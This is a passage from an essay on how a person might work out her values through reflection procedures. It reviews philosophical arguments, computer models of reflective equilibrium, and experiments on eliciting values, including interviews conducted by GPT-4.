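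Gloor infers that if Ruth is fit to make such decisions before she has reflected, she may also be fit to form some moral convictions that early. The objection that people choose a doctor without being fit to practice medicine is weaker than it looks, because they can find out how the doctor's earlier patients fared, while Ruth has no list of people whose values a procedure got right. A better objection is that the inference shows only that she is as fit for one kind of judgment as for the other. Perhaps she is bad at both, and makes decisions about company and order only because she can't start without them, whereas she could put off deciding what she owes to strangers.

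She can have copies of herself try each arrangement, as she could to test for path dependence, so Gloor's inference matters most when the copies disagree. Someone then has to choose between them, and it may well be more sensible to base that choice on what she thinks of malaria than on what she thinks of solitude.

### Testing for a single answer

Carlsmith and Gloor both suspect that careful reflection can lead to different conclusions, but neither gives evidence of how often it would. Some philosophers have tried to find out with computer simulations of reflective equilibrium, the best-known account of how people ought to work out their views.

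Nelson Goodman proposed the method, and John Rawls named it reflective equilibrium. A person starts with her judgments, such as that she ought to save a drowning child, and looks for principles that would account for them. Where the two conflict, she adjusts one or the other until they fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* notes that judgments can be general as well as particular. They differ from principles because the person actually holds them, while principles are candidate summaries of her outlook.

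Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this into a model that a computer can run. The model has a fixed pool of sentences and a fixed set of valid arguments that connect them. The simulated person accepts some of the sentences, and these are her commitments. Her theory is a smaller set of sentences that she uses as principles. A formula scores the pair:

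Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

Account is high when the theory implies all of a person's commitments and nothing else. Systematicity is high when a few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness is high when she has kept the commitments she began with. The weights on these three measures add up to one. The program picks the theory that scores best with her present commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats until neither changes.

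One of the paper's examples uses seven sentences, which are just letters in the original. Here they are with Ruth's concerns filled in:

1. Do the most good for everyone who can feel.
2. Put yourself and those close to you first, and help others when it costs little.
3. Ruth shouldn't buy eggs from caged hens.
4. Ruth ought to give the workshop money away.
5. Ruth ought to ruin a coat to save a drowning child.
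6. Ruth may help a friend before a stranger in greater need.
7. Ruth owes something to the man who taught her the trade.

Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5, and contradicts 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7, and contradicts 4. Ruth starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7, which are consistent but unsystematic. Beisbart and colleagues set the weights at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

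In the run they describe, Ruth first adopts sentences 2 and 3 as her principles and gives up the idea that she ought to donate the money. Then she drops 3 as a principle, because a theory with one principle is more systematic. Finally she drops 3 as a commitment too, since her theory no longer accounts for it. She buys the workshop and has no opinion about hens. In another ending with exactly the same score, she adopts sentence 1, gives the money away, stops favoring friends, and has no opinion about her old teacher. The program breaks the tie at random. If Ruth had started out rejecting sentence 6, which is about helping a friend, there would have been only one best ending, and her savings would have gone to strangers.

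Ruth might well object that she cared about the hens and lost them for the sake of tidiness. That result comes from the weights. Giving faithfulness more weight would make the method more conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method itself should fix the weights, whether they should vary with the topic, or whether each person may choose her own. This is a numerical version of Carlsmith's question about simplicity and intuition.

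Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran four versions of the model with many different weights, starting commitments and sets of arguments. In 58% of the set-ups, they found more than one best state. The best states also lay further apart when faithfulness to a simulated person's initial opinions had less weight. In the version that did best overall, 76% of the endings reached were best states, but the runs reached only 49% of all the best states. A person who finds one good equilibrium may therefore not know that others exist.

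*Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) summarizes a more encouraging earlier study by Freivogel alone. He used one set of weights that tends to produce fully coherent results, and counted only the endings that runs reached. Of the starting positions that led to a fully coherent equilibrium, about 77% led to only one. But when he compared pairs of randomly chosen starting positions that each had a single ending, the two endings were the same in only about 27% of pairs. Reflection did make the positions more compatible: about 7% of the paired starting positions could be combined without contradiction, compared with 31% of the paired endings. Most of the agreement seems to come from the preference for systematic theories.

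In these models, everyone has the whole pool of sentences and all the arguments from the start. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a rival model in which cases arrive one at a time, as they would in the quiet house. When a case clashes with a principle, a simulated person can ignore her intuition, set the case aside, change the principle, or become more tolerant of cases that don't quite fit it. Two people with the same starting point can respond differently to the same clash without either misapplying the method. Baumgaertner and Lassiter ensured that each person would reach an equilibrium, and gave people shared intuitions, shared first principles or shared ways of handling conflict. Groups still had surprising difficulty settling on a small number of equilibria.

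Brun and colleagues also describe later work by the same pair, in which groups converged more often when their members communicated. But each member treated the others' verdicts as precedents, so some of this agreement came from imitation. If Ruth wants to know whether her copies agree because of the arguments, she should probably keep them apart until they have finished.

These simulations don't show how a real person's reflection would end, and how the order of questions affects real people is a matter for experiments. The simulated people consider only six to nine sentences, mostly random letters without content, and Freivogel and Cacean warn against extending their results to larger pools. Richer material might constrain people more, or it might give them more ways to break ties. But the simulations do bear on one of Carlsmith's claims, because the people in Beisbart's model have every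 argument available in their small world, and often more than one outcome is still equally good. So full information and a precise method don't guarantee a single answer, even when somebody has already chosen the weights.

### What the selves agree on

Carlsmith concedes that he may not need a single answer about his values to call some choices mistakes. Few if any of his plausible idealized selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible. If he spent his life eating bricks, he could fairly call it a mistake, even if those selves disagreed about everything else. Similarly, people who can't agree on a voting rule can all reject one under which everybody loses horribly.

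Freivogel's simulations give this view some support. In one set of runs, he tried every possible starting position in 30 different sets of arguments. Typically, about 870 starting positions led to only 22 different fully coherent equilibria. Reflection therefore reduced the number of whole outlooks, but it ruled out no single opinion for everybody, because every sentence and its negation appeared in some equilibrium. It ruled out more for one person at a time. Of nearly 31,000 individual set-ups, only eight led to endings that together included every sentence and its negation. In the rest, reflection ruled out at least one opinion, though possibly only one out of seven.

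This makes the concession more important than Carlsmith's examples suggest. People can reject a life of eating bricks without any procedure. But suppose nearly all of Ruth's copies stopped buying eggs from caged hens, whether they had company or not, and across several orders and sets of weights. She would have learned something about herself that she couldn't easily dismiss as an accident of the procedure's design, even if the copies split evenly over the workshop.

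Ruth would still have to decide which copies to count. Somebody could rewire a copy until it wanted only bricks, and Carlsmith excludes such selves because they aren't remotely plausible idealizations of him. Excluding them is itself a judgment about procedures, of the kind he says the world can't settle for anyone. But this judgment is much easier, because Ruth can be sure that rewiring isn't reflection without knowing whether ten years of solitude are better than five.

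Carlsmith goes further, holding that Ruth wouldn't be bound by the result even if every procedure agreed. When a friend of his was upset that his idealized self might be someone like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and whatever had produced it. This view is harder to accept. If every procedure Ruth was willing to consider led to the same conclusion, and she rejected it only because she disliked it, she would look much like a person who refuses to be wrong. The friend's case is persuasive because he has a reason to reject the result. By his present values, a process that makes him cruel is a bad process. His reaction to the result is therefore evidence about the procedure, which he can weigh against the evidence in its favor.

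### Procedures as advisors

In practice, Carlsmith treats idealized selves as advisors. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time, see how other people's lives feel, and replay events with some detail changed. He trusts it more because it isn't much cleverer than he is and can't alter its own mind. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He can also imagine it building a civilization of ghosts that think for ages and report back. He would defer to them strongly at first and less as they became harder to understand. At some point, he thinks, judging whether they had gone wrong would become a matter of deciding whom to follow rather than discovering a fact.

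Ruth could use both the quiet house and the decision tree in this way. She would learn from the tree which category her quick judgments lead to, and from the house how a year of argument affects those judgments. If the two results differed, she would look for the question on which they diverged. But the designer's guarantee covers Ruth's values only if she has to accept the category she reaches. If she can reject it, the tree protects her from a bad result no better than other advice would.

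How much a person should stake on the advice depends on what she already believes. Gloor compares moral views to mountains seen through fog. Someone who sees mostly fog, or who sees several mountains but finds none appealing, has little to lose by exploring with an open mind. But someone who sees the landscape clearly and is already committed to one mountain gives something up when she hands the choice to an open-minded procedure. Gloor thinks this loss would be as bad as missing a moral truth, because in both cases a person is moved by finding some way of doing good so compelling that she wants to organize her life around it.

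So Ruth should let a procedure change only those convictions she is willing to lose. She hardly has an opinion about the workshop, so she can let the procedure change it completely. If she is certain about the hens, she can hold that conviction fixed, as a conservative reasoner would. Beisbart and colleagues say their model could easily give some commitments more weight than others, which would have the same effect.

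This policy protects bad convictions as well as good ones. A slaveholder who was certain of his rights would have kept that certainty out of any procedure that threatened it. Gloor's condition that the person must know the options well is only a limited safeguard, since the slaveholder, like Kant, would judge for himself whether he met it. Someone who defers completely to a procedure can at least end up rejecting everything she believed before. Ruth can get some of that benefit at less risk by asking a copy to reflect with no convictions protected, and reading its report before she decides whether to believe it.

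## Do structured and open questions draw out different values? Experiments with individuals

Researchers can put structured questions to one group of people and open questions to a similar group, then compare the answers. This lets them test part of the disagreement about structure, because each side makes a factual claim. People who favor open questions say that prepared ones leave out whatever the designer didn't think of, while people who favor structure say that someone left to herself forgets much of what she cares about. Both may be right, and either kind of question might also change a person's values while drawing them out.

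The experiments deal with smaller matters than a person's whole outlook, such as business schools, jam, kidneys and stolen bread.

### What people leave off their own lists

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down everything that mattered to them in a decision they knew well. In two studies, the decision was which business school to attend, and the students had already made it. In a third, it was which summer internship to take, and they were still looking for one. The students then received a prepared list of about thirty objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of those matched something they had already written. Objectives they ticked but couldn't match were ones they had missed.

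| | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Business school | Business school | Summer internship |
| Students in the analysis | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives on the prepared list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Objectives ticked, on average | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Ticked and already on the student's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Ticked but missed at first | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

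The students missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later said were relevant, and much of what they missed wasn't trivial. In the second study, they ranked their ten most important objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Of these students, 35% hadn't written down the objective they ranked first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five.

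The third study gave people a week to think, a reminder partway through, and encouragement to consult others. They still missed about as many objectives. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the missed objectives at 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed themselves.

Bond and colleagues also describe interviews Keeney held in the mid-1990s, when the disk-drive maker Seagate was combining about a dozen software firms it had bought. Keeney asked 12 executives what the new company should aim for. Each interview lasted about an hour and included prompts about customers, shareholders, society and the executive's own hopes. Each executive could then correct and extend a written version. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, and only one had named more than half.

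The managers agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence than the students' ticks, since a manager can accept a shared list without caring about every item on it. But the managers left out a great deal even though they were motivated, had help, and were talking about their own work.

This is a problem with the quiet house for Ruth. If she sets her own agenda there, she may leave out half of what matters to her, and the third study gives little reason to think a longer stay alone would fix this. Her advisor can prompt her, but then she has to wonder whether to trust the prompts.

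### Revealed or suggested

A question *reveals* a value if it brings to mind one the person already held, and *suggests* a value if the person adopts it because they were asked. Suppose Ruth ticks "leave something beautiful behind" on a prepared list. She may have cared about this for years without putting it into words, or it may just sound like something a boat restorer ought to care about, and she might not be able to tell which.

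Bond and colleagues think it unlikely that students ticked extra items to look thorough, because the answers were anonymous and the students later rated many of the extra items as highly important. The students also left about half of each prepared list unticked, so they weren't agreeing to everything.

As a further check in the third study, the researchers slipped an objective that nobody had mentioned, the chance to mentor other employees, into the set that students rated. It averaged only 2.9, while an ordinary objective that just five students had ticked averaged 4.7. This shows that the students were paying attention when they rated. But the mentoring item wasn't on the prepared list, so the result doesn't rule out that the list suggested objectives to them. A stronger test would put several attractive decoys on the list and count how many people adopted them.

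The size of the gap also depends on how finely the designer divides things up. The internship list had separate entries for "enhances my resume" and for being more attractive to future employers. A longer list would probably have turned up more "missed" objectives, so one half isn't a fixed fact about human memory. (There was an error in the other direction too. Students were generous about matching. One counted an enjoyable environment as the same thing as making good contacts.)

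The studies also didn't separate ends from means. Someone who forgets to list his résumé may not have forgotten anything he values for its own sake. Ruth could write "children's lives" and forget "malaria nets" without missing a value, if she values the nets only as a way to save those lives.

The best evidence that people had these objectives all along comes from a follow-up study, *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010). It tested several ways of getting people to list more objectives without showing them a full prepared list. The most effective were giving people the names of categories, and warning them that important objectives were missing while challenging them to do better. Both produced more objectives of no lower quality. Showing people sample objectives, or challenging them without the warning, helped less.

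A warning that something is missing doesn't name any particular objective, so whatever people added must have come from them. They may have made some of it up under pressure, but then the quality would probably have dropped.

This also suggests that an advisor could start by asking Ruth for her own list, then tell her that she has probably left out something important, then name a few broad categories such as people, animals and things, and show her a prepared list only at the end. The word "things" might well have been enough to remind her of the beautiful boat that nobody sails. Each step risks more suggestion than the one before, but if the advisor records when each value came up, Ruth can be more suspicious of the later ones.

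### What happens when people explain themselves

Open questions usually ask for reasons, and giving reasons can change a preference. The best-known demonstration is *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), which compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who first analyzed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than students who didn't.

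Their second study is more useful here because it included both an open task and a structured one. In it, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analyzed the reasons for their preferences, deciding for themselves what was relevant. Others had to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither task.

Wilson and Schooler give a different explanation for each result. Analyzing reasons can focus a person on poor criteria, which she then uses to choose. Evaluating many attributes can make her judgments more moderate, so that she sees less difference between the options. If both explanations are right, Ruth should expect an open conversation to give too much weight to whatever she happened to say, and a long questionnaire to make the workshop and the malaria nets look more alike than they are.

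Expert ratings are a doubtful standard for judging someone's preferences. If Ruth likes a runny jam that professional tasters mark down, she hasn't made a mistake. Expert opinion is a better standard in the second study, because experts may know things about a course that a student would want to know. But no panel of experts could set the standard for Ruth's moral views, and anyone who trusted a panel to do so could ask it instead of reflecting.

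Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept part of this, granting that when people's attitudes change after they give reasons, this doesn't show that reflection did any harm. The new attitudes might even be better informed and less impulsive. They still think reflection can do harm, because people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences. Their experiment judged choices by later satisfaction. Students who had explained their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it a few weeks later than those who had not.

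That seems a fair test of a poster, but it is less fair for values, since Ruth might give up the workshop, miss it every day, and still think she had decided correctly.

Something similar happens with moral questions. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), people discussed which of two patients should receive a kidney. Four changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant while reasoning about it. Two did so when the interviewer asked why a patient's dependents did or didn't matter. Another had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't count, but then got stuck on this point because they seemed to indicate how good the patient's life would be.

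This last change looks like progress, because the person found a consideration they did care about behind one they had dismissed. But people can find a respectable reason for almost anything, and an interviewer who keeps asking will get one. A second interview some weeks later would help to show whether the person does care about the consideration, because a reason that merely came to mind in the first interview would probably no longer matter to them.

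### Exercises for patients

Medicine has much larger experiments on whether such questions help. A patient choosing between two surgeries, or deciding whether to have a screening test, often has to weigh things that only she can weigh. Many hospitals give patients materials to help with this, and some of these include an exercise for working out what matters to them. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, reviewed randomized trials of 43 such exercises. In about half of the trials, people faced the decision in real life, and in most of the others they were asked to imagine it.

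The control groups also received information and, at most, some encouragement to think about what mattered to them. The trials therefore compare materials that only encourage thought with exercises that require people to write, rate, choose or talk.

Witteman and colleagues could pool the results for two measures. *Values congruence* means that a patient's choice fits the values she has stated. *Decisional conflict* is a questionnaire score for how uncertain, uninformed and unsupported she feels. In the 11 trials with usable figures on congruence, the exercises reduced the share of people who chose against their stated values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). In 14 trials, decisional conflict fell by a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a small effect.

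Some of the exercises force a trade-off. In the *time trade-off*, for instance, a person says how many of her remaining years she would give up to avoid spending the rest of her life in poor health. A simple rating scale lets her give ten out of ten to both comfort and survival. Witteman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of exercise on either measure, although forcing a trade-off might be expected to help more, since people mostly get stuck when two things they want conflict. With so few trials, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

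One group of exercises, *multicriteria decision analysis*, did better than the rest on congruence. In these exercises, a patient rates how much each consideration matters, and a model calculates how well each option fits her ratings. Witteman and colleagues point out that the better results may be because the exercise resembles the test. The model shows her which option fits her ratings, and she succeeds on the test if she chooses an option that fits her values. Ruth's decision tree would also do well on congruence if she followed the category it gave her. Congruence is a useful measure of whether people act on their stated values, but it doesn't test the values themselves.

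The review also doesn't show that a structured exercise is better than a good conversation at helping people choose what they value. Five of the trials tested open discussion, and Witteman and colleagues describe the results as not strong, but their summaries of those trials give no result for congruence.

Trials of discussion with individuals had varied results. In one, of 894 women with heavy menstrual bleeding, those who had a discussion chose the more invasive treatment less often and were more satisfied, while information alone didn't affect treatment choices. In another, of 99 people with advanced cancer of the digestive system, discussion improved communication about their care but also increased their distress. Perhaps facing a hard question is sometimes distressing. People may avoid that distress with a rating scale, partly because they can fill it in without thinking much about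 dying.

Two structured exercises can also draw out different values. In a trial about prostate-cancer screening, some men aged 50 to 70 made a series of choices between hypothetical options, while others rated and ranked the considerations directly. Slightly fewer men named dying as the most important consideration after the series of choices than in the control group, whereas rating and ranking increased the importance men gave to dying. Neither exercise affected how many men intended to have the test.

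So the format changed what the men said they valued but not what they planned to do. This is somewhat reassuring if Ruth only has to decide about the workshop, but less so if someone records her stated values and acts on them for her, as the designer of a tree might.

### The same question on another day

A researcher can also check a method without an outside standard by asking the same person the same question again. *Test-retest stability* is the degree to which the answers agree. A related check is to vary the order of the questions, which is the simplest experimental test for path dependence.

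In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether professional philosophers, who think about moral cases for a living, are less influenced than other people by the order in which they see those cases. Philosophers and two comparison groups judged hypothetical cases involving familiar moral distinctions, such as the one between doing harm and allowing it. Order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as anyone else's. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

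The order of the cases matters more when it affects principles than when it affects verdicts. If it influences which principle a person adopts in reflective equilibrium, a small accident at the start can affect every judgment they later check against that principle.

In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce order effects, and the effects were no smaller among people who reported expertise on the issue or said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. The pause was short, and someone with a year could work through the cases in many orders. But Ruth shouldn't assume that being careful or feeling sure protects her from order effects.

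The kidney studies tested whether people answered repeated questions consistently, rather than whether order affected their answers. In the larger of the two studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, with 52 people, most of the changed answers came from three controversial pairs of patients, on which people gave their usual answer 86–88% of the time. That figure was above 99% for pairs where nearly everyone agreed about who should get the kidney. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to each repeated pair.

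A score of 86% still leaves considerable inconsistency. If a person picks one patient 86% of the time, two of her answers chosen at random will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Someone who chose by coin flip twenty times would score about 59% on average, because the measure counts whichever patient was chosen more often.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. They had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, since people were 99% consistent on one pair that differed in all five respects.

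The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact about the patients, such as years of life gained or time on the waiting list. People changed their answers most when these weights made the two patients come out nearly equal.

This is fairly good news for anyone who wants to know their own values, because people mostly waver when, by their own standards, the choice doesn't matter much. But in the decision tree, this wavering can have large effects. If Ruth is almost evenly divided about strangers, a slight change of mood sends her into the other half of the tree and to a very different set of values. A procedure that recorded how much weight she gave to strangers would show only a slight change.

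*Moral Change or Noise?* repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Their answers to repeated choices changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the weights themselves changed.

The more consistent half of the participants tended to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Another 153 people changed their answers often, kept using many of the facts, and weighted them quite differently from one session to the next. An AI model trained on some of one such person's choices also made more errors in predicting that person's other choices. With one method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group.

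The researchers admit that these patterns are hard to interpret. Someone who relies on fewer facts by the fifth session may have worked out what she cares about, or she may be tired of the task. A person whose weights keep shifting may not have settled views yet, or may be weighing each case afresh because so much is at stake for the patients. Since the same choices fit either explanation, the researchers conclude that a method must record people's reasons as well as their choices to separate moral change from noise.

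But asking for reasons can change the answers, as it did with the jam. Researchers could check for this by asking only half of the participants to explain themselves. If that half's later choices moved in a direction that the other half's didn't, being asked to explain probably caused the change.

### Interviews by language models

A language model can follow a designer's plan while asking follow-up questions, which allows some of the freedom of a conversation. Two early experiments tried this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Today's models would surely ask better questions, so the results matter mainly for what they show about the formats.

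Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, recruited 388 people and gave each of them five minutes to convey their preferences on one topic. The moral topic was when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Some wrote a paragraph without help. Others answered GPT-4's open-ended questions, answered its yes-or-no questions, or judged tricky cases it made up. Then everyone judged a new set of cases. GPT-4 predicted these judgments from what each person had said, and the researchers scored each method by the probability GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual answers.

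In the bread experiment, predictions were better when the model had asked the person questions than when it had no information about them. Yes-or-no questions did somewhat better than paragraphs people wrote themselves, but with about 30 people per method, the difference could have been due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't firmly establish whether open or closed questions about morality work better.

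The yes-or-no questions were also less restrictive than they sound, because people could add whatever they liked. One person said yes to stealing for a starving child and explained that it would help a child in need. Another answer was that stealing from a closed shop is wrong because it damages the shop. Ruth's tree would discard these explanations. If yes-or-no questions do work well, it may be partly because people add explanations to their answers.

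People who wrote a paragraph overestimated how well it covered their views, much as the business students would have overestimated their lists. On a seven-point scale, they rated their coverage of their views on stealing bread at 5.4 before seeing the test cases and 4.8 afterward. For a paragraph about what they liked to read, the rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed anyone's views. They compared the share of people who said yes to each test case after an interview with the share who did so after writing a paragraph, and found no shift. This is only weak evidence that the interviews left views unchanged. If the questions had made some people stricter and others more lenient, the changes would have canceled out. The comparison group had also just spent several minutes thinking about the topic. The bread groups were small, too. Only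 30 people wrote a paragraph, and the model interviewed 91. On a case that divided people evenly, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about ten percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a fairly large effect.

The second experiment examined people's values in more depth. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and politics. Each participant chose a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should take into account.

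If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, the interviewer asked what good it was meant to protect, or asked for a story about a time when the person had lived by it. The aim was to produce a "values card", a short list of things the person pays attention to when choosing and considers part of living well. One card was about helping the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. The process usually took about 15 minutes, and 97% of the participants ended up with a card, including some who had started with "Abortion is murder".

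Most participants agreed that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about, and people who began with slogans agreed as much as the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the interview got past the slogans to something more personal. They may be right about many participants, but agreement afterwards is rather weak evidence, for the reason Carlsmith gives about approving of a procedure after going through it.

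The format also determines what can count as a value. Someone who says that abortion is murder may well be repeating a slogan, but she may also hold the considered view that a fetus has the same right to life as a child. A card about finding wise people to talk to leaves out that view, even if it accurately describes something else she cares about. Some of the agreement the researchers found between people with different politics may come from setting aside the claims they disagree about. A participant would hardly notice this structure, because the interviewer let her say anything she liked.

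In a later step, GPT-4 wrote short stories about a person who moves from one participant's value to another's, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers designed the stories to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story could sway people. They could test this by showing half the participants a story in which the same person makes the opposite move. If most people in both groups said that the person had become wiser, the storytelling would explain their answers.

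Some newer tools make it easier to separate a person's own ideas from what the interviewer adds. With *Reflecti-Mate*, for instance, people write before anyone prompts them, so researchers have a record, like the business students' own lists, of what each person already had in mind.

### From minutes to years

These experiments were far shorter than a year in the quiet house. Li's participants had five minutes, and even the kidney studies lasted only about two weeks. Nobody in them spent a month with transplant patients or read the best critics of their view. *Moral Change or Noise?* itself says that larger changes are to be expected over longer periods.

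Short experiments are better at refuting claims than at supporting them. The studies of students and philosophers count heavily against the claims that people know what matters to them once they stop and think, and that training in philosophy removes order effects. The studies also pose some difficulty for the defender of the quiet house, who can't simply assume that more time will help. She has to explain what Ruth will do with the time that the students didn't do with their week.

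They can't show whether a small effect fades or grows. Suppose Ruth's verdict about animals depends today on which of two cases she read first. After a year she will have read hundreds of cases in many different orders, and the first two may no longer matter. Or they may have led her in the first week to a principle that has influenced how she reads all the others. Benefits can also take time to appear. Witteman and colleagues mention a trial in which an exercise reduced patients' regret, but not until a year after they had acted on their decision.

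The measures used in these experiments also favor structure. Bond and colleagues counted ticks on a prepared list, Li and colleagues scored predictions of yes-or-no verdicts, and the kidney researchers recorded forced choices between two patients. If an open conversation had led someone to a value that nobody else had thought of, most of these measures would have missed it. So the experiments are better at detecting what open questions leave out than what prepared questions leave out.

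A more informative experiment would recruit people facing a real and lasting decision, such as how much of their income to give away, and randomly assign them to start with either open reflection or structured questions. After six months, the groups would swap formats. A year after that, interviewers who didn't know which format each person had used first would ask what they valued and how much they had given. If the two groups gave similar answers, which format came first probably wouldn't matter much for someone willing to try both. If they still differed, Ruth would have reason to worry about which one she tried first.

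## Does structure prevent fanatical and unintended results?

An experiment like that could show whether the two formats lead people to different values. It would be much less useful for estimating how often either format produces terrible results, because these are probably rare and may take years to appear. Work on that question consists mostly of arguments, plus some experiments on group discussion.

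### What can go wrong in the quiet house

*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* lists several pitfalls of reflection procedures. Gloor thinks people could avoid all of them in theory but might well not in practice. Different kinds of structure would block most of these pitfalls, but some have much worse drawbacks than others.

He calls one pitfall "going off the rails". The quiet house is a strange place with an enormous number of options, and a stay there could last longer than a lifetime. Ruth might have a breakdown, or lock in some values just to get out. A decision tree makes a breakdown unlikely because it is short and dull. It does less to prevent impulsive choices, since someone bored by the twelfth question can click "yes" on the remaining eight. A waiting period would work better. If the advisor accepted Ruth's specification only after she confirmed it a month later,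 she could change her mind in a calmer mood. The quiet house could have this rule without the tree's other restrictions.

In an addiction trap, an experience is so enjoyable that the person forgets why she started it, as with the centuries of simulated pleasure. The tree offers no experiences, so nobody gets addicted to it, but Ruth also can't find out what intense pleasure or pain is like before she decides how much each should count. A timer that ended every simulation after a day would let her learn most of this. It would have to be one she couldn't switch off, because she will want more time when she most needs the timer, so the earlier Ruth would in effect be designing the later Ruth's procedure.

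Unfairly persuasive arguments are harder to block. Gloor imagines a candy, inspired by the Narnia stories, so delicious that people would give up all their other values to get more. To them, this might feel like becoming convinced of a candy-focused morality. He thinks a person could run into such things by asking the advisor for arguments that persuade lots of people. A designer could ban that kind of search and leave the library open. The tree goes much further by fixing every word Ruth reads. This excludes arguments that work like the candy, but it also excludes Bentham's question about animals unless the designer has thought of it.

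Ruth could ask someone who hasn't tasted the candy to review her change of heart. But a reviewer who had never thought about animals might think a person who read a book and stopped eating eggs was just as bewitched. The reviewer could ask for written reasons. Bentham could give his in a few sentences, while the candy eater could only say that you have to taste it. But a nurse back from a malaria ward might also say that you have to have been there, so requiring written reasons could rule out her change of heart too.

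The people in Ruth's simulations, including her own copies, may refuse to take part. The tree avoids this problem because it involves only Ruth, but without copies she loses the reports she uses to test for path dependence. A refusal might also be informative. If every copy she assigns to forty years of nursing quits in the second week, she has probably asked for more than she would agree to herself.

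Structure could make one pitfall worse. In a value attack, someone simulates a person's reflection to try to influence how it ends. An attacker might simulate Ruth's year in the quiet house thousands of times to find a letter from an old friend that would change her mind, then make sure she receives it. Blocking all messages to the house would stop the letter, but it would also keep out honest news. A fixed procedure is much easier to simulate than a free one, and an attacker who changed a single ending in the designer's file would affect everyone who used the tree. However, a designer can publish a tree for others to check, which is hard to do with a year of private conversation.

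(Gloor's list also includes subtle pressure from the AI advisor, a danger for any procedure that has one.)

Gloor isn't sure how much avoidable mistakes should count against a procedure. He points out that if people make mistakes while reflecting, they shouldn't place too much hope in open-minded reflection, but if they make mistakes now, they shouldn't be quick to form convictions either. In any case, the easiest protections to adopt here are small, separate rules: a waiting period, a timer, a ban on one kind of search. None of them needs a list of endings, so the danger of unintended results is a reason for some structure but only a weak reason for the tree.

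### What the guarantee depends on

The list of endings is mainly useful for preventing fanatical results. No path can lead to a category the designer has left out, so the guarantee is as reliable as the designer's judgment of what is fanatical.

Suppose the advisor considers 100 categories, ten of them fanatical, and misjudges a tenth of the fanatical categories and a tenth of the acceptable ones. It deletes nine of the ten fanatical categories and nine of the ninety acceptable ones. If people would otherwise spread evenly over the categories, the share with fanatical values falls from 10% to about 1% (one of the remaining 82 categories). That large gain might justify losing nine acceptable categories if the mistakes were random, but they probably wouldn't be. The acceptable views most likely to look fanatical are demanding ones that hardly anyone holds yet.

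Suppose a designer lives in the English port of Bristol in 1750, when the slave trade is legal and respectable. He owns no slaves and sincerely wants to keep fanaticism out of his tree. He must decide whether to admit the values of an early abolitionist, who thinks that nobody may own a person and that this matters more than property, contracts, the law or the city's prosperity.

The designer might exclude any view that lets one aim override all others. The abolitionist's view seems to do that, since it gives no weight to a merchant's legal title or to the sailors who would lose their work. The designer therefore excludes it. He doesn't count the enslaved people in the hold of the merchant's ship, so he doesn't notice that the merchant lets profit override nearly everything in their lives.

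The designer might instead judge views by the conduct they allow, and exclude those that permit force or deceit against people who disagree. This rule would accept an abolitionist who preaches, petitions and refuses to buy sugar, but exclude one who hides a runaway and lies to the owner, though most people today would admire him. If it protected everyone, it would also exclude the slave trade at once, because the people in the hold disagree with it and the merchant keeps them there with chains. But the designer can apply the rule only if he already knows whose disagreement counts, which is roughly what the abolitionist and the merchant are arguing about.

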